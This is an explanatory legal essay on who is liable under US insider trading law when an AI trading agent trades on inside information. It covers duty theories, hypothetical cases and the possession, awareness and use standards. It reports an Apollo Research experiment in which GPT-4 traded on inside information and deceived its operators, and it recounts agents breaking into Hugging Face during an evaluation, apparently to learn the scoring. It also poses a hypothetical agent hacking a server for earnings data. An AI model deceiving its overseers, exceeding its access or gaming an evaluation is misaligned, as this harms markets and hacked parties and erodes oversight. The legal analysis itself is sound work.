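# Who is liable when an AI agent trades on inside information

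## What insider trading law forbids and what a trading agent does

Insider trading is buying or selling shares or other securities on the basis of important information that the public does not have, in breach of a duty of trust. A typical offender is a company director who learns of a takeover offer and buys shares before the announcement. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, sues offenders, and federal prosecutors can seek prison sentences. The offence depends largely on a person's state of mind: what the trader knew, whether that knowledge led to the trade, and whether the trader meant to deceive.

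A trading agent is an AI system built on a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that can gather information, decide on trades and place orders without a person approving each step. Such an agent can come across secret information much as an employee can. If it then trades at a profit, the trade may look exactly like insider trading, although no person chose it. Joseph Hall, a securities lawyer, argues in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that liability in this field depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why", and that agents which pursue goals for long periods without human direction conflict directly with that requirement.

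### The five elements of the offence

Michael, Griswold and colleagues, in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, break the US offence into five elements:

1. Somebody bought or sold a security; an investor who hears good news and merely keeps the shares they already own commits no offence.
2. The trader acted on the basis of the information, which some courts take to mean knowing possession at the time of the trade and others take to mean actual use.
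3. The information was inside information, that is, information about a security that is not public and that would matter to a reasonable investor (US lawyers call it material nonpublic information, or MNPI).
4. The trade breached a fiduciary duty or a similar duty of trust or confidence, owed for instance to a company's shareholders or to the source of the information.
5. The defendant had scienter, the guilty state of mind that US securities fraud requires: an intent to deceive or, in most courts, a high degree of recklessness.

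Knowing more than other investors is therefore legal in itself. Bondi and Wheatley (2023), in *The Law of Insider Trading*, give the example of an investor who counts the trucks leaving a warehouse from a public road to judge how well a product is selling. Under the mosaic theory, investors may also combine many pieces of information, some of them confidential, as long as no piece is important enough on its own to count as material. The theory would appeal to anyone defending the trades of an agent that reads thousands of documents, but it gives little protection if even one of those documents was both secret and important.

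SEC Rule 14e-3 creates an exception to the duty element that could matter in merger cases. Once a bidder has taken substantial steps towards a tender offer, a public offer to buy a company's shares directly from its shareholders, the rule bans trading on inside information about the bid even if no one broke a duty.

### Where the ban comes from and who enforces it

No federal statute defines insider trading or explicitly bans it. The ban grew out of a general prohibition of fraud that doesn't mention insiders. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 outlaws "any manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" that violates SEC rules, and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 makes it unlawful for "any person" to engage in conduct that operates as a fraud in connection with a securities trade.

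According to the Congressional Research Service's *Insider Trading* (2021), the SEC first applied the rule to trading on the open market in 1961, when it acted against a partner in a brokerage firm who had sold Curtiss-Wright shares after learning from a director that the company was about to cut its dividend. In 1968 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that anyone holding inside information had to disclose it or refrain from trading. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in 1980, in the case of Vincent Chiarella, who worked for a financial printer, identified takeover targets from documents at the press and bought their shares. The Court reversed his conviction because the jury had not been required to find that he had any relationship of trust with the people who sold those shares.

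That choice causes much of the difficulty over AI agents. Under a rule of equal access, a court would mainly need to know who held the information and who traded. Under a rule against fraud, it must also find that somebody deceived somebody else, a requirement that is hard to apply to software that nobody told to deceive anyone.

Congress could replace the case law with a statutory definition of insider trading. The House passed an Insider Trading Prohibition Act in the 2021–22 Congress, and Senator Jack Reed introduced a bill of the same name in August 2026. Reed's bill, according to American Banker's *Reed bill seeks clearer federal insider trading rules*, would cover a person who trades on information while aware that it is material and nonpublic and that someone obtained it wrongfully. Because this definition depends on a person's awareness, it would not by itself settle what happens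 when only an agent had read the information.

The SEC brings civil actions, in which it can ask a court to order the defendant not to commit future violations, to repay the profit and to pay a penalty. The Department of Justice brings criminal prosecutions, with or without a referral from the SEC. It can charge a violation of Rule 10b-5 or use a separate securities fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1348. Like the rule, that statute does not mention insider trading, as Manabat points out in *Artificial Insider*. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while the SEC need only show that its version is more likely than not to be true.

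Private investors have a narrower right to sue. *Section 20A of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934*, which Congress added in 1988, lets people sue if they traded the same class of security on the opposite side of the market at about the same time as the violator. Wiggin and Dana's *New Risks Faced by Plaintiffs Prosecuting Private Causes of Action* notes that the statute limits their damages to the violator's profit or avoided loss.

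Civil and criminal cases often run side by side over the same conduct. On 9 November 2026 a federal judge in New York entered a civil judgment, with the defendant's consent, against an employee of a company that submits corporate filings to EDGAR, the SEC's public database. The employee had worked with an accomplice to trade on filings before they were published. *Court bars EDGAR filing agent employee after insider trading guilty plea* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that the SEC recovered more than $500,000 and that the employee had also pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy. All five elements are easy to find in such a case because one person read the document, owed the duty and made the trade.

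### How a trading agent works

Using an agent separates those functions. In May 2026 Robinhood, a US brokerage for ordinary investors, announced a service that lets customers connect an AI agent of their choice to a dedicated account. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives a fair picture of how this kind of trading works.

The process starts when the model receives written instructions in ordinary language. A customer might ask for a portfolio with 20% in one stock and 80% in another. A bank would add standing instructions about risk limits, forbidden securities and the use of confidential information.

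The agent then collects the information it needs. A language model only produces text, so other software carries out requests that the model writes in a set format (search the news, open this file, fetch the account balance) and adds the results to the model's working text. Robinhood's service connects agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking them to outside systems, and lets them see the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Inside information is most likely to get in during retrieval. Once a confidential memo is in the model's working text, it can influence everything the model writes afterwards, even if the model is told to ignore it. A reliable barrier therefore has to be outside the model, in the permissions that determine which files the agent can open.

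Inside information can also enter earlier, when the model is trained. Gesmer Updegrove's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC* raises the possibility that a firm trains a model on confidential data, such as records of its clients' orders. The agent can then draw on information stored in the model's parameters without opening any document.

Before it acts, the model usually writes out a reasoning trace, in which it compares prices, weighs the risks and settles on a plan. The trace resembles a trader's notes and would interest any investigator, but its value as evidence depends on its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reports what produced the decision.

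Finally, the model writes a request that names the security, the quantity and the type of order, and the broker's system executes it. Robinhood's customers can review each order first or let the agent trade without asking. The result of the trade returns to the model as more text, and the cycle begins again.

Computers have traded on fixed rules for decades. Two of Robinhood's sample instructions show how an AI agent can do more. One tells the agent to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls 2% or more in a day. Conventional software could do that, and anyone could read the rule to see why it bought. The other tells the agent to look through news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. This leaves the agent to choose the sources, the stocks and the test for picking them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which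 oversees US brokerage firms, makes the same distinction. FINRA's *GenAI* defines AI agents as systems that plan, decide and act "without predefined rules or logic programming".

This distinction matters for liability because when a fixed algorithm breaks a trading rule, somebody wrote the line of code responsible. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Husch Blackwell, notes that the US derivatives regulator has consistently held firms responsible for their algorithms' trades, but that nobody knows how those precedents apply to a system that generates orders on its own logic. FINRA warns that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them, misuse sensitive data, and reason through so many steps that outcomes become hard to trace. According to FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, they also lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A junior banker who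 overhears news of a merger knows to stop and call the compliance department, even if no manual covers that exact situation.

A written prohibition does not guarantee compliance either. Manabat describes an experiment by the research group Apollo Research in which OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as a trading agent in a simulation, traded on inside information under pressure and then deceived its operators about it. GPT-4 is several generations old, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may be less likely to behave this way, but they still advise firms to consider controls beyond instructions.

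### Who could be a defendant

The agent itself cannot be held liable because it is software, with no legal personality and no money to pay a penalty. Michael and colleagues add that the SEC does not need to attribute a guilty mind to a model, since it can look instead at the people and procedures around the model.

The most obvious defendant is the deployer, the firm or individual that the agent trades for and that keeps the profit. A firm can know things only through people, so a case against it tends to lead back to the employees who configured or supervised the agent. Michael and colleagues single out staff who bring in data, develop the model, approve it for compliance, manage the portfolio, trade, or watch for suspicious trades. A court may in some circumstances attribute what such people knew and did to the firm, though a firm is not automatically treated as knowing everything its employees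 know. The employees can also be defendants themselves.

The trade also involves the broker that carries out the order and, when it is not also the deployer, the developer, meaning the company that trained the model or built the agent software. Both have reasons to say that the trade was someone else's. Robinhood tells customers that they are "ultimately responsible" for their agents' trades, and its *Put institutional power to work* adds that the company "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. Terms like these can settle whether the broker or the customer bears a loss, but they do not bind the SEC or prosecutors, who did not sign them. The Husch Blackwell lawyers expect developer, platform and user to contest responsibility for years unless Congress steps in. In June 2026, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, Democrats on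 the House Financial Services Committee pressed the SEC's chairman for the agency's views on agentic trading, citing among other concerns "the accountability of AI developers".

### Four cases

No court has yet decided which of these defendants is liable. As of July 2026, Michael and colleagues knew of no reported case about insider trading by or through an AI model, and Manabat found no statute or SEC rule on the subject. No such case had come to light by early December 2026, though an unpublished investigation could easily go unnoticed. The argument therefore relies on hypotheticals, four of which cover most of the issues.

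In the tip case, a bank runs a trading agent under a standing instruction never to use inside information. An employee tells the agent that a listed company is about to announce a merger. The agent buys 100,000 of the company's shares at $40, waits for the announcement and sells at $52, for a profit of $1.2 million. The employee knew about the merger but did not place the order, and the bank had forbidden what the agent did.

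The shared-files case has no tipper. An agent researching a company searches its firm's document store, finds another team's confidential deal file, which someone had failed to lock, and trades on the contents. The firm's computers record that the agent opened the file, but no employee knew this at the time of the trade. Michael and colleagues warn of a similar problem they call cross-deal contamination, in which agents draw material from several live deals into one shared pool and confidential facts from one deal surface in work on another.

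In the break-in case, the deployer asks the agent only for profitable trades. On its own initiative, the agent breaks into a company's server, reads unreleased earnings figures, and buys the company's shares. This scenario was far-fetched until July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any human instructing them to. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks how regulators could respond to a similar incident in the securities markets, and whether anything could replace scienter if no person is behind the crime.

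In the retail case, an individual connects a personal agent to a brokerage account and turns off the approval step, and the agent trades on inside information. It may have found the information in its owner's inbox or somewhere the owner has never looked. The owner has no compliance department, and no colleagues whose knowledge a court could attribute to anyone. One company built the agent, another executed the trade, and the owner may first learn of the trade from the account statement.

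## Whose duty is broken when an agent is told, finds or steals the information

As a rule, trading on secret information is an offence only if somebody has broken a duty of trust. In *United States v. Newman* (2014), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, overturned two portfolio managers' insider trading convictions and remarked that "nothing in the law requires a symmetry of information" in securities markets, as quoted in the National Law Review. A language model cannot owe a duty of trust, so a court judging an agent's trade has to find a person or firm whose duty the trade broke.

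### The classical theory, misappropriation and tips

The classical theory covers insiders. A company's directors, executives and the investment bankers who act for it owe a duty to its shareholders, so they must either disclose what they know or refrain from trading. Chiarella, the printing worker, was not an insider, so his silence was not fraud.

The misappropriation theory covers outsiders who betray a confidence. The Supreme Court adopted it in 1997 in *United States v. O'Hagan*, in which a law firm partner had traded on a client's plans for a takeover bid. O'Hagan deceived the source of the information by using it secretly, although he was not working on the deal and owed no duty to the target's shareholders. If he had told the source that he planned to trade, there would have been no deception under federal securities law, but he might still have broken a state-law duty of loyalty.

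The ban on insider trading also extends to people who receive the information from someone else. The leading case is *Dirks v. SEC* (1983). Raymond Dirks, a broker, learned from a former officer of a company that it was committing a massive fraud, and he told clients, who traded. The Supreme Court cleared him because the officer had gained nothing by talking. As Bondi and Wheatley set out the rule, the person who gives the tip must have breached a duty by disclosing the information and received a personal benefit. The recipient, or tippee, must have known or had reason to know of the breach, and must have used the information in a trade.

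The benefit can be something other than money, such as a better reputation or simply giving the information as a gift to a relative or friend who trades. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court confirmed that a tipper who makes such a gift to a relative need not get anything valuable in return, but it did not say whether a gift to a stranger would count.

The tipper must also understand that they are "violating a confidence", though they need not know the legal nature of their breach. SEC Actions' *The Second Circuit Crafts A Significant Insider Trading Ruling* reports that the Second Circuit applied this test in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Obus* (2012), where the SEC alleged that a man had learned secret information at work and told a friend at a hedge fund, who passed it on.

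### Whether an agent can be a tippee

In the tip case, an employee tells a bank's agent about a coming merger and the agent buys the shares. The agent can't legally be a tippee, because a tippee is liable for knowingly taking part in someone else's breach of duty, and software can't share in a duty when it can't owe one. The agent is better seen as the means by which the information reaches a person or firm. Rule 10b-5 applies to anyone who acts "directly or indirectly", so it still covers a tip routed through software.

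That makes the bank the possible tippee, and the case depends on why the employee spoke. An employee who hopes that a profitable trade will raise their own bonus is seeking a personal benefit. One who mentions the merger while asking the agent to draft a memo probably isn't, and may not think that typing into the bank's own software violates a confidence. In the Apollo Research experiment, as Manabat describes it, the simulated employee who passed on the merger news also told the agent that trading on it was not allowed, so a prosecutor would struggle to present that message as a gift of trading profits.

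A simpler theory, which doesn't require a tip, applies if the employee knew of the merger because the bank was advising the company. The bank itself then owes its client a duty, and when its account buys the client's shares, it is using the client's secret for its own profit. If the client is the bidder and the agent buys shares in the target, misappropriation fits better, as it did for O'Hagan. On either theory, the bank owes the duty whether a person or the agent placed the order. The instruction never to use inside information doesn't remove that duty, though it is good evidence that nobody at the bank meant to deceive the client.

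The case is much weaker if the employee heard the news from a friend at the company. The friend is then the original tipper, and the bank is at the end of a chain of tips. In *Newman*, the court overturned the convictions partly because there was no evidence that the defendants knew who the original sources were or why they had talked. An agent that receives one typed sentence about a merger may have no record of where the news came from, which would leave the same gap in the evidence. The gap would matter less in a tender offer, since Rule 14e-3 does not require a breach of duty.

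### Information that nobody handed over

In the shared-files case, the colleague who forgot to lock the deal file gained nothing and did not know that an agent would read it. The relevant duty is again the firm's own, usually under a contract. Michael and colleagues point out that a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) may forbid using deal information to obtain any financial benefit. They find similar limits in data vendors' terms, licences for alternative data such as card-spending records, and joint-venture documents.

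A contract of this kind can support a fraud case even if the parties are not fiduciaries. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-2, a person who agrees to keep information confidential owes a duty of trust for the purposes of misappropriation. SEC Actions' *Pushing the Edges of Insider Trading* draws a slightly narrower rule from *SEC v. Cuban*, which held that an agreement with certain features may create the necessary relationship. Whether a breach supports a fraud case therefore depends largely on the contract's wording. A promise not to trade on a data set comes close to the duty in *O'Hagan*, but a firm whose agent ignores a clause that only limits how many users may log in has probably just broken a contract.

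An agent that uses hundreds of data sets may be subject to hundreds of such clauses, and a firm can't tell which ones a trade broke unless it knows which data the agent used. Michael and colleagues advise firms to record each restricted data set's source, the limits on its use and the date it arrived, partly because old information is less likely to be material. Such records are harder to apply to training data, which the agent draws on without opening a file.

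In the retail case, whether the owner breaks a duty depends on how the information reached their inbox. If it came from the owner's employer, the owner is an insider or has accepted it in confidence, and a trade for the owner's account can break that duty. If the owner's spouse sent it, Rule 10b5-2 presumes a duty of trust, as it does between parents and children and between siblings. A stranger's misdirected email probably creates no duty. If the agent found the information somewhere the owner has never looked, the owner could be liable as a tippee only if someone had leaked it in breach of a duty and the owner knew or should have known of the breach. An owner who never saw the message has a strong argument that they did not know and had no reason to.

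### Trading in a related company

If a firm tells its agent not to buy shares in the company named in a deal file, the agent may still buy shares in a similar company whose price the deal is likely to raise. Lawyers call this shadow trading, and one case has tested it. Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to acquire the company. He bought options in Incyte, another drug company, and made $107,066 when the announcement raised both share prices. A jury found him liable in April 2024, and the judge then fined him three times his profit (Baker and Erroll, 2024, *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty*).

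According to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading*, the trial court found that news about one company was material to the other because both belonged to the same niche of the drug market. It also found that Panuwat owed Medivation a duty not to trade in the other company's shares, because doing so violated his confidentiality agreement and Medivation's insider trading policy. The policy barred employees with inside information from trading in the securities of "another publicly traded company". Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Novel 'Shadow Trading' Case Lacked Key Piece, Exec Says* (2025) reports Panuwat's reply that the policy allowed his trades, so he broke no duty and deceived nobody.

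The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard Panuwat's appeal on 11 June 2026. The judges appeared divided, according to Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026). One called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and pressed the agency on whether a written policy overrides the more general duty that arises when an employer entrusts someone with a secret. Another thought the policy's drafters "knew what they were doing" when they chose broad words. The firm expects Panuwat to win a new trial at most. No ruling had been found by early December 2026.

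The outcome matters for trading agents because language models are good at finding links between companies, and a list of forbidden securities that names only the client will not stop them from using those links. If the court ties the duty to the written policy, the wording of a firm's documents could decide which of its agent's trades are unlawful, and many of those documents address employees and don't mention software. If the court accepts the broader duty, any trade that exploits a client's secret might be unlawful. Neither result would necessarily lead to many cases soon, because the SEC, as Manabat notes, has moved away from novel theories and back towards traditional insider trading cases.

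### When the agent breaks in

In the break-in case, the deployer owes the hacked company no duty, because nobody confided in the deployer or tipped it. Under the theories discussed so far, there is no securities fraud, and a trial court reached that conclusion in the leading case on hacking.

In October 2007 Oleksandr Dorozhko, who lived in Ukraine, put $42,500 into a new US brokerage account. At 2:15 p.m. on 17 October, a hacker downloaded IMS Health's unreleased earnings from a server that another firm ran. Starting 37 minutes later, Dorozhko spent nearly all the money in the account on options that would pay off only if IMS shares fell steeply within days. The shares dropped about 28% when the market opened the next morning, and he made $286,456.59. The SEC alleged that he was the hacker. The trial judge refused to keep the money frozen, because Dorozhko owed no duty to IMS, to the firm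 running the server or to the people he traded with.

The Second Circuit set that decision aside in *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009). The judges reasoned that *Chiarella* and *O'Hagan* were about silence, which is fraud only if a person has a duty to speak, whereas everyone has a duty not to mislead. A hacker who poses as an authorised user to steal information is therefore "plainly deceptive", with or without a fiduciary duty. The judges were less sure about a hacker who gets in by exploiting a weakness in the code, which might be "mere theft". They sent the case back for the trial court to decide which had happened. Bondi and Wheatley report that Dorozhko's lawyer could no longer reach him, and the SEC won unopposed.

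The law has stayed unsettled since. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had said in 2007 that a scheme is deceptive only if it breaches a duty of candid disclosure. JD Supra noted the apparent conflict with *Dorozhko* when that decision came out. Colesanti (2025) writes in *Accountable AI and Insider Trading* of the "legal unpredictability" of the hacking cases that followed. According to Manabat's summary of that article, the SEC has won such cases, but courts have not always relied on Rule 10b-5 or called the conduct insider trading, which can spare defendants heavier penalties. Manabat also describes the hacking itself as sufficient in *Dorozhko*, which goes further than the opinion does.

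A deployer's liability could therefore depend on a technical detail that no person chose. If the agent logged in with an employee's password, it misled the server's operator about who was logging in, but if it got in through a software flaw, it may have deceived nobody. The link between the intrusion and the trade would be easier to prove than deception. In *Dorozhko* the trial court found that link in the short time between the hack and the trades, and an agent's logs would normally record a similar sequence.

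OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR reported the following month that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The agents bought no securities, and nobody has accused OpenAI of insider trading over the attack. But an agent that a firm judges by its trading profits could have a similar reason to look for unreleased earnings figures.

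If such an agent did use a false identity, the person deceived would be whoever controlled access to the server, but it is much harder to say who deceived them. Rule 10b-5 covers what a "person" does, and in the SEC's account of *Dorozhko* the same man lied and traded. In the break-in case, the false login comes from software, and the deployer's staff have said nothing untrue. The SEC would have to persuade a court to treat that login as the deployer's own misrepresentation, and would then still face the problem of intent that Hall raises.

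The deployer's position might not change much even if an employee later noticed the stolen figures and let the agent go on trading. The employee would know about the theft but would owe the hacked company no duty and would have told no lie, so the case would still rest on the agent's deception. Manabat thinks it unlikely that the SEC would bring a traditional Rule 10b-5 case over an AI system's own hacking, though he expects some liability under the securities laws more generally. The trial judge in *Dorozhko* suggested that prosecutors use other criminal statutes against people who hack and trade. But federal computer-crime law applies mainly to people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and no person does so when the agent breaks in on its own.

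## Trading "on the basis of" information: possession, awareness and use

To establish liability, the government must show both a breach of duty and a connection between the information and the trade. Courts disagree about how close that connection has to be. Nelson (2025), in *Scienter Potentia Est*, gives the example of an employee who plans to sell shares in her company on Friday to make a down payment on a home. During the week she learns that a competitor is about to buy the company, and on Friday she sells as planned.

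Suppose a trader with no written trading plan knows inside information when she sells, but it plays no part in her decision. She has traded on the basis of that information under the knowing possession standard, but not under the use standard, which requires the information to have influenced her decision. A third standard, awareness, comes from an SEC rule. It is close to knowing possession but has its own defences, which would not help her because she has no written trading plan.

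All three standards assume that the person who trades is also the one who has the information. When an AI agent trades, the information may be in the software while the shares go to a person or firm that has never seen it.

### How the courts split

The argument for a knowing possession standard comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Teicher* (1993). Victor Teicher was an arbitrageur, a trader who specialises in the shares of takeover targets. Michael David, a junior lawyer at Paul Weiss, told him about bids that the firm's clients were planning. On 21 February 1986, David said that Dominion Textile was going to bid for Avondale Mills. Teicher bought Avondale shares that day and over the following week, and made about $37,000 when the bid became public. The trial judge told the jury that the government did not have to prove that the defendants traded because of the information,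 only that they knowingly possessed it when they traded.

The appeals judges gave several reasons for favouring that instruction. One was that information, unlike a loaded weapon, "can not lay idle in the human brain". A trader who knows a secret may go ahead with a planned purchase that public news would otherwise have stopped, and no outsider could tell. But the judges did not decide the point, holding instead that any error was harmless because no reasonable jury could have believed an arbitrageur ignored such tips. Horwich notes in *The Myriad Ways SEC Rule 10b5-1 Is Invalid* that the same court later treated these non-binding remarks as settled law, although the juries in those cases had also received stricter instructions than the standard required.

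The Eleventh Circuit adopted a use test instead in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Adler* (1998). Harvey Pegram, a director of the electronics manufacturer Comptronix, attended a board meeting on 14 September 1989 where, according to the SEC, the directors heard that the company would lose most or all of its orders from its largest customer. Five days later Pegram began selling 20,000 shares, which saved him $17,625 when the news came out. He said he had already planned the sale to buy a truck for his son's business. He had discussed it with his broker two weeks before the meeting, and he kept nearly 98% of his shares.

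The court held that the SEC had to prove that Pegram used the information. To make this easier, it added that trading while holding inside information creates "a strong inference" of use, which the insider can rebut with evidence of another reason for the trade. Pegram's evidence was strong, but the court still sent the case to a jury because the news might have hastened his sale or changed the price he would accept. An insider can therefore use information by letting it affect the timing or price of a trade that was already planned. The jury never decided whether Pegram had done so. His case ended in March 2000 with a final injunction, which the SEC announced in *Richard F. Adler, et al* (2000).

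Five months after *Adler*, the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Smith* (1998) applied the use standard to a criminal case. Richard Smith, a vice president at the software company PDA Engineering, bet against its shares before it released a disappointing earnings forecast. The Los Angeles Times' *Conviction Upheld in PDA Insider-Trading Case* (1998) quotes a voicemail in which he told a colleague he would short the stock "because I know it's going to go down". The court required proof of use and rejected *Adler*'s inference for criminal trials, where a court may not presume an element that prosecutors must prove. It upheld the conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that, to convict, it had to find that Smith sold because of inside information "that he knowingly possessed". The use standard thus requires knowledge of the information as well as a causal link between it and the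 trade.

Two later courts also required proof that the trader used the information. In *United States v. Anderson* (2008), the Eighth Circuit said that the government must prove that the defendant "actually used the information". In *Fried v. Stiefel Laboratories* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit followed *Adler*. Neither court relied on the rule that the SEC had written to settle the question, according to Axelrod and Engelmyer's *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*.

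### The SEC's awareness rule

The SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1 in 2000, after the government lost the argument over the standard in *Adler* and *Smith*. Paragraph (b), in the eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, treats a trade as being on the basis of inside information if "the person making the purchase or sale was aware" of it at the time. The SEC reasoned that a trader who is aware of inside information inevitably uses it.

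Horwich argues that the SEC had no power to write this definition, because section 10(b) makes it unlawful to "use or employ" a deceptive device, and merely knowing something while trading is not using it. He compares the trader to someone who owns a repair manual but fixes the machine without looking at it. He also relies on *O'Hagan*, the misappropriation case about the law partner, in which the Supreme Court said that the fraud is complete when the fiduciary "uses the information" to trade. He objects, too, that the SEC meant the rule's defences to be the only ones, so a trader who could prove by other means that the information made no difference would still be liable.

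Other scholars are less critical of the SEC's position. Horwich reports that Donald Langevoort thinks the agency was entitled to adopt the rule. Donna Nagy would apply a knowing-possession test to a company's own directors, officers and controlling shareholders, who have to disclose what they know before they trade, and would require proof of use for everyone else. That distinction matters for AI agents because the deployer will often be an outsider to the company whose shares it buys.

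Horwich wrote in late 2023, when courts still deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, and Axelrod and Engelmyer think courts may now be more inclined to interpret section 10(b) for themselves and to require use. The rule could still survive, because section 10(b) expressly directs the SEC to write rules against deceptive devices and a court might accept an awareness standard as a reasonable way of doing that. But the SEC would have to persuade the court that trading while aware of inside information is deceptive in itself.

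Courts had been inconsistent even before 2024. Horwich's survey includes a 2020 appellate decision that upheld convictions under a use test and a 2014 ruling by an Illinois trial court that applied the awareness rule to a criminal charge. In a civil case, also in Illinois, the judge told jurors that a defendant was not liable if he "would have made the exact same trade" without the information. That instruction makes use a practical question, which a jury could also ask about an AI agent.

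Nelson proposes a compromise in which possession creates a rebuttable presumption of use. This would respect the Supreme Court's view that securities fraud requires intentional misconduct, and the government would not have to prove what a trader was thinking. The employee with the down payment could escape liability by proving why she sold. The Eleventh Circuit distinguished this kind of presumption from its own inference. It suggested that the SEC could adopt a rule requiring the trader, rather than the agency, to persuade the jury on the question of use. European Union law also starts from a presumption of use.

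For trading agents, a presumption has the advantage of placing the burden on the deployer, who normally controls the agent's records. But a deployer may be unable to explain why a model chose a trade, and the presumption could then be nearly impossible to rebut. In criminal cases, it would also conflict with *Smith*.

### Whose awareness counts

The test in Rule 10b5-1(b) is what "the person making the purchase or sale" knew. An AI agent is not a legal person, but a firm is, and the rule expressly provides for "a person other than a natural person". In the tip and shared-files cases, the person making the purchase is therefore the firm whose account bought the shares. In the retail case, it is the owner of the account, even if the owner was asleep when the agent traded.

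Whether that person was aware is a harder question. Horwich reports that when the SEC adopted the rule, it defined "aware" as "having knowledge; conscious; cognizant". A court can apply this definition without deciding whether a language model is conscious, since the model is not the buyer. If only the model read the confidential memo, the buyer was not aware of its contents in the ordinary sense.

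In 2022 the SEC offered a broader definition that also covers people who deliberately avoid finding out that information is secret and important, or who are reckless about whether it is. The SEC might use this against a deployer that gives an agent access to every file in the firm and makes sure nobody checks what it reads. However, the wording fits awkwardly because it describes a person who has the information and ignores signs that it is secret or important, not one who never had it. Michael and colleagues see a risk for firms whose employees know, or consciously avoid knowing, that a model can use inside information in breach of a duty. But an employee can know that this could happen without knowing any particular inside information, such as a planned merger.

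The argument in *Teicher* that information cannot lie idle in a human brain also applies differently to firms, because a firm can store information on a server without using it. A bank that advises on mergers usually holds inside information about several companies, and its traders may know none of it. The bank's possession of a file is therefore weak evidence of why it traded. Once an AI agent has copied the file into its working text, the argument applies again, because the contents may change even an order that the agent was already planning.

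### Plans, programs and walls

Rule 10b5-1 provides two defences that a deployer might try to use. Paragraph (c)(1) protects people who committed to a trade before they learned the inside information. They must have signed a binding contract, instructed someone else to trade, or adopted a written plan. The arrangement must also state the amount, price and date of the trades, include "a written formula or algorithm, or computer program" for working them out, or give the person no later influence over them.

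Robinhood's sample instruction to buy $100 of a stock whenever it falls 2% in a day could easily meet the formula test. The instruction to research and build a portfolio of AI suppliers is a harder case. A deployer could argue that the agent is literally a computer program for determining amounts, prices and dates, and that nothing in the rule requires the program to ignore later news. But the SEC said it designed the defences for cases in which inside information "was not a factor in the trading decision". If an agent reads a secret memo on Monday and decides to buy on Tuesday, it made that decision after receiving the information, even though the program was already in place.

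The option of giving up later influence requires "any other person" who influences the trades to be unaware of the inside information. Software is not a person, so a deployer could claim that the agent's knowledge doesn't count. A court would probably resist that reading, because it would protect trades that the inside information had caused.

The defence makes more sense when the owner has the information and the agent does not. Suppose an investor gives an agent full discretion under a written plan, gives up all control over it, and later learns of a secret merger that the agent does not have information about. The secret would then play no part in the agent's purchases. But the investor must really have given up control, which would be hard to prove if the service let customers redirect their agents at any moment.

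Few agents could meet the remaining conditions. An investor who is not a director or officer must wait 30 days after adopting a plan before the first trade, while directors and officers must wait between 90 and 120 days. Any change to the amount, price or timing of the trades counts as a new plan and restarts the wait. The person who adopts the plan must also act in good faith throughout. Jacobs, Parlovecchio and colleagues describe the 2023 charges against the chief executive Terren Peizer in *White Collar Defense Attorneys React to DOJ and SEC Enforcement Actions*. Prosecutors accused him of adopting one plan an hour after learning that his company's largest customer would end its contract. An investor who switches on an agent an hour after learning inside information would be in no better position, even if the agent did its research independently.

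Under paragraph (c)(2), a firm can show that it did not trade on the basis of inside information if "the individual making the investment decision" on its behalf was unaware of the information and the firm had reasonable policies to stop such individuals from trading unlawfully. This is the legal basis for the information barriers that separate a bank's deal teams from its traders.

Nobody fits that description well when an agent chooses the trade. The firm could name the portfolio manager who set up the agent. That person probably knew nothing about the merger, but did not decide to buy the shares. If a court concludes that no individual made the decision, the firm may be unable to use the defence at all, because it has to prove that a particular individual was unaware of the information. A court could also treat the agent as the decision-maker, which would match the purpose of the wall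 but stretch the ordinary meaning of "individual".

A human approval step would change the analysis, with a slightly perverse result. An employee who approves every order without seeing the agent's sources seems to be the individual who made the decision, and to have been unaware of the inside information. If the agent's summary mentions the merger, the employee becomes aware by reading it. A firm could therefore have a better claim to the first half of the defence if it keeps its approvers ignorant than if it informs them properly, although a court might then find its policies unreasonable.

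### The tip and shared-files cases under each standard

The choice of standard affects the result only if a court treats the firm as knowing what some of its employees knew. In the tip case, that means the employee who told the agent about the merger. In the shared-files case, it means the deal team, who knew about the deal but not that the agent had opened their file. The table assumes that the court attributes this knowledge to the firm and that the trade broke a duty.

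| Standard | Tip case | Shared-files case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing possession | Met when the agent buys, whatever its reasons | Met even if the agent never opened the file |
| Awareness, under Rule 10b5-1 | Met, unless the firm proves that the individual who made the decision was unaware and its policies were reasonable | The same, with a dispute over whether reasonable policies would have kept the agent out of the file |
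| Use, with *Adler*'s inference | The court infers use; the bank can offer evidence of another reason | The court infers use, and the record of the agent opening the file makes the inference hard to rebut |
| Use, in a criminal case under *Smith* | Prosecutors must prove that the message led to the purchase | Prosecutors must prove that the file's contents led to the purchase, not just that the agent opened it |

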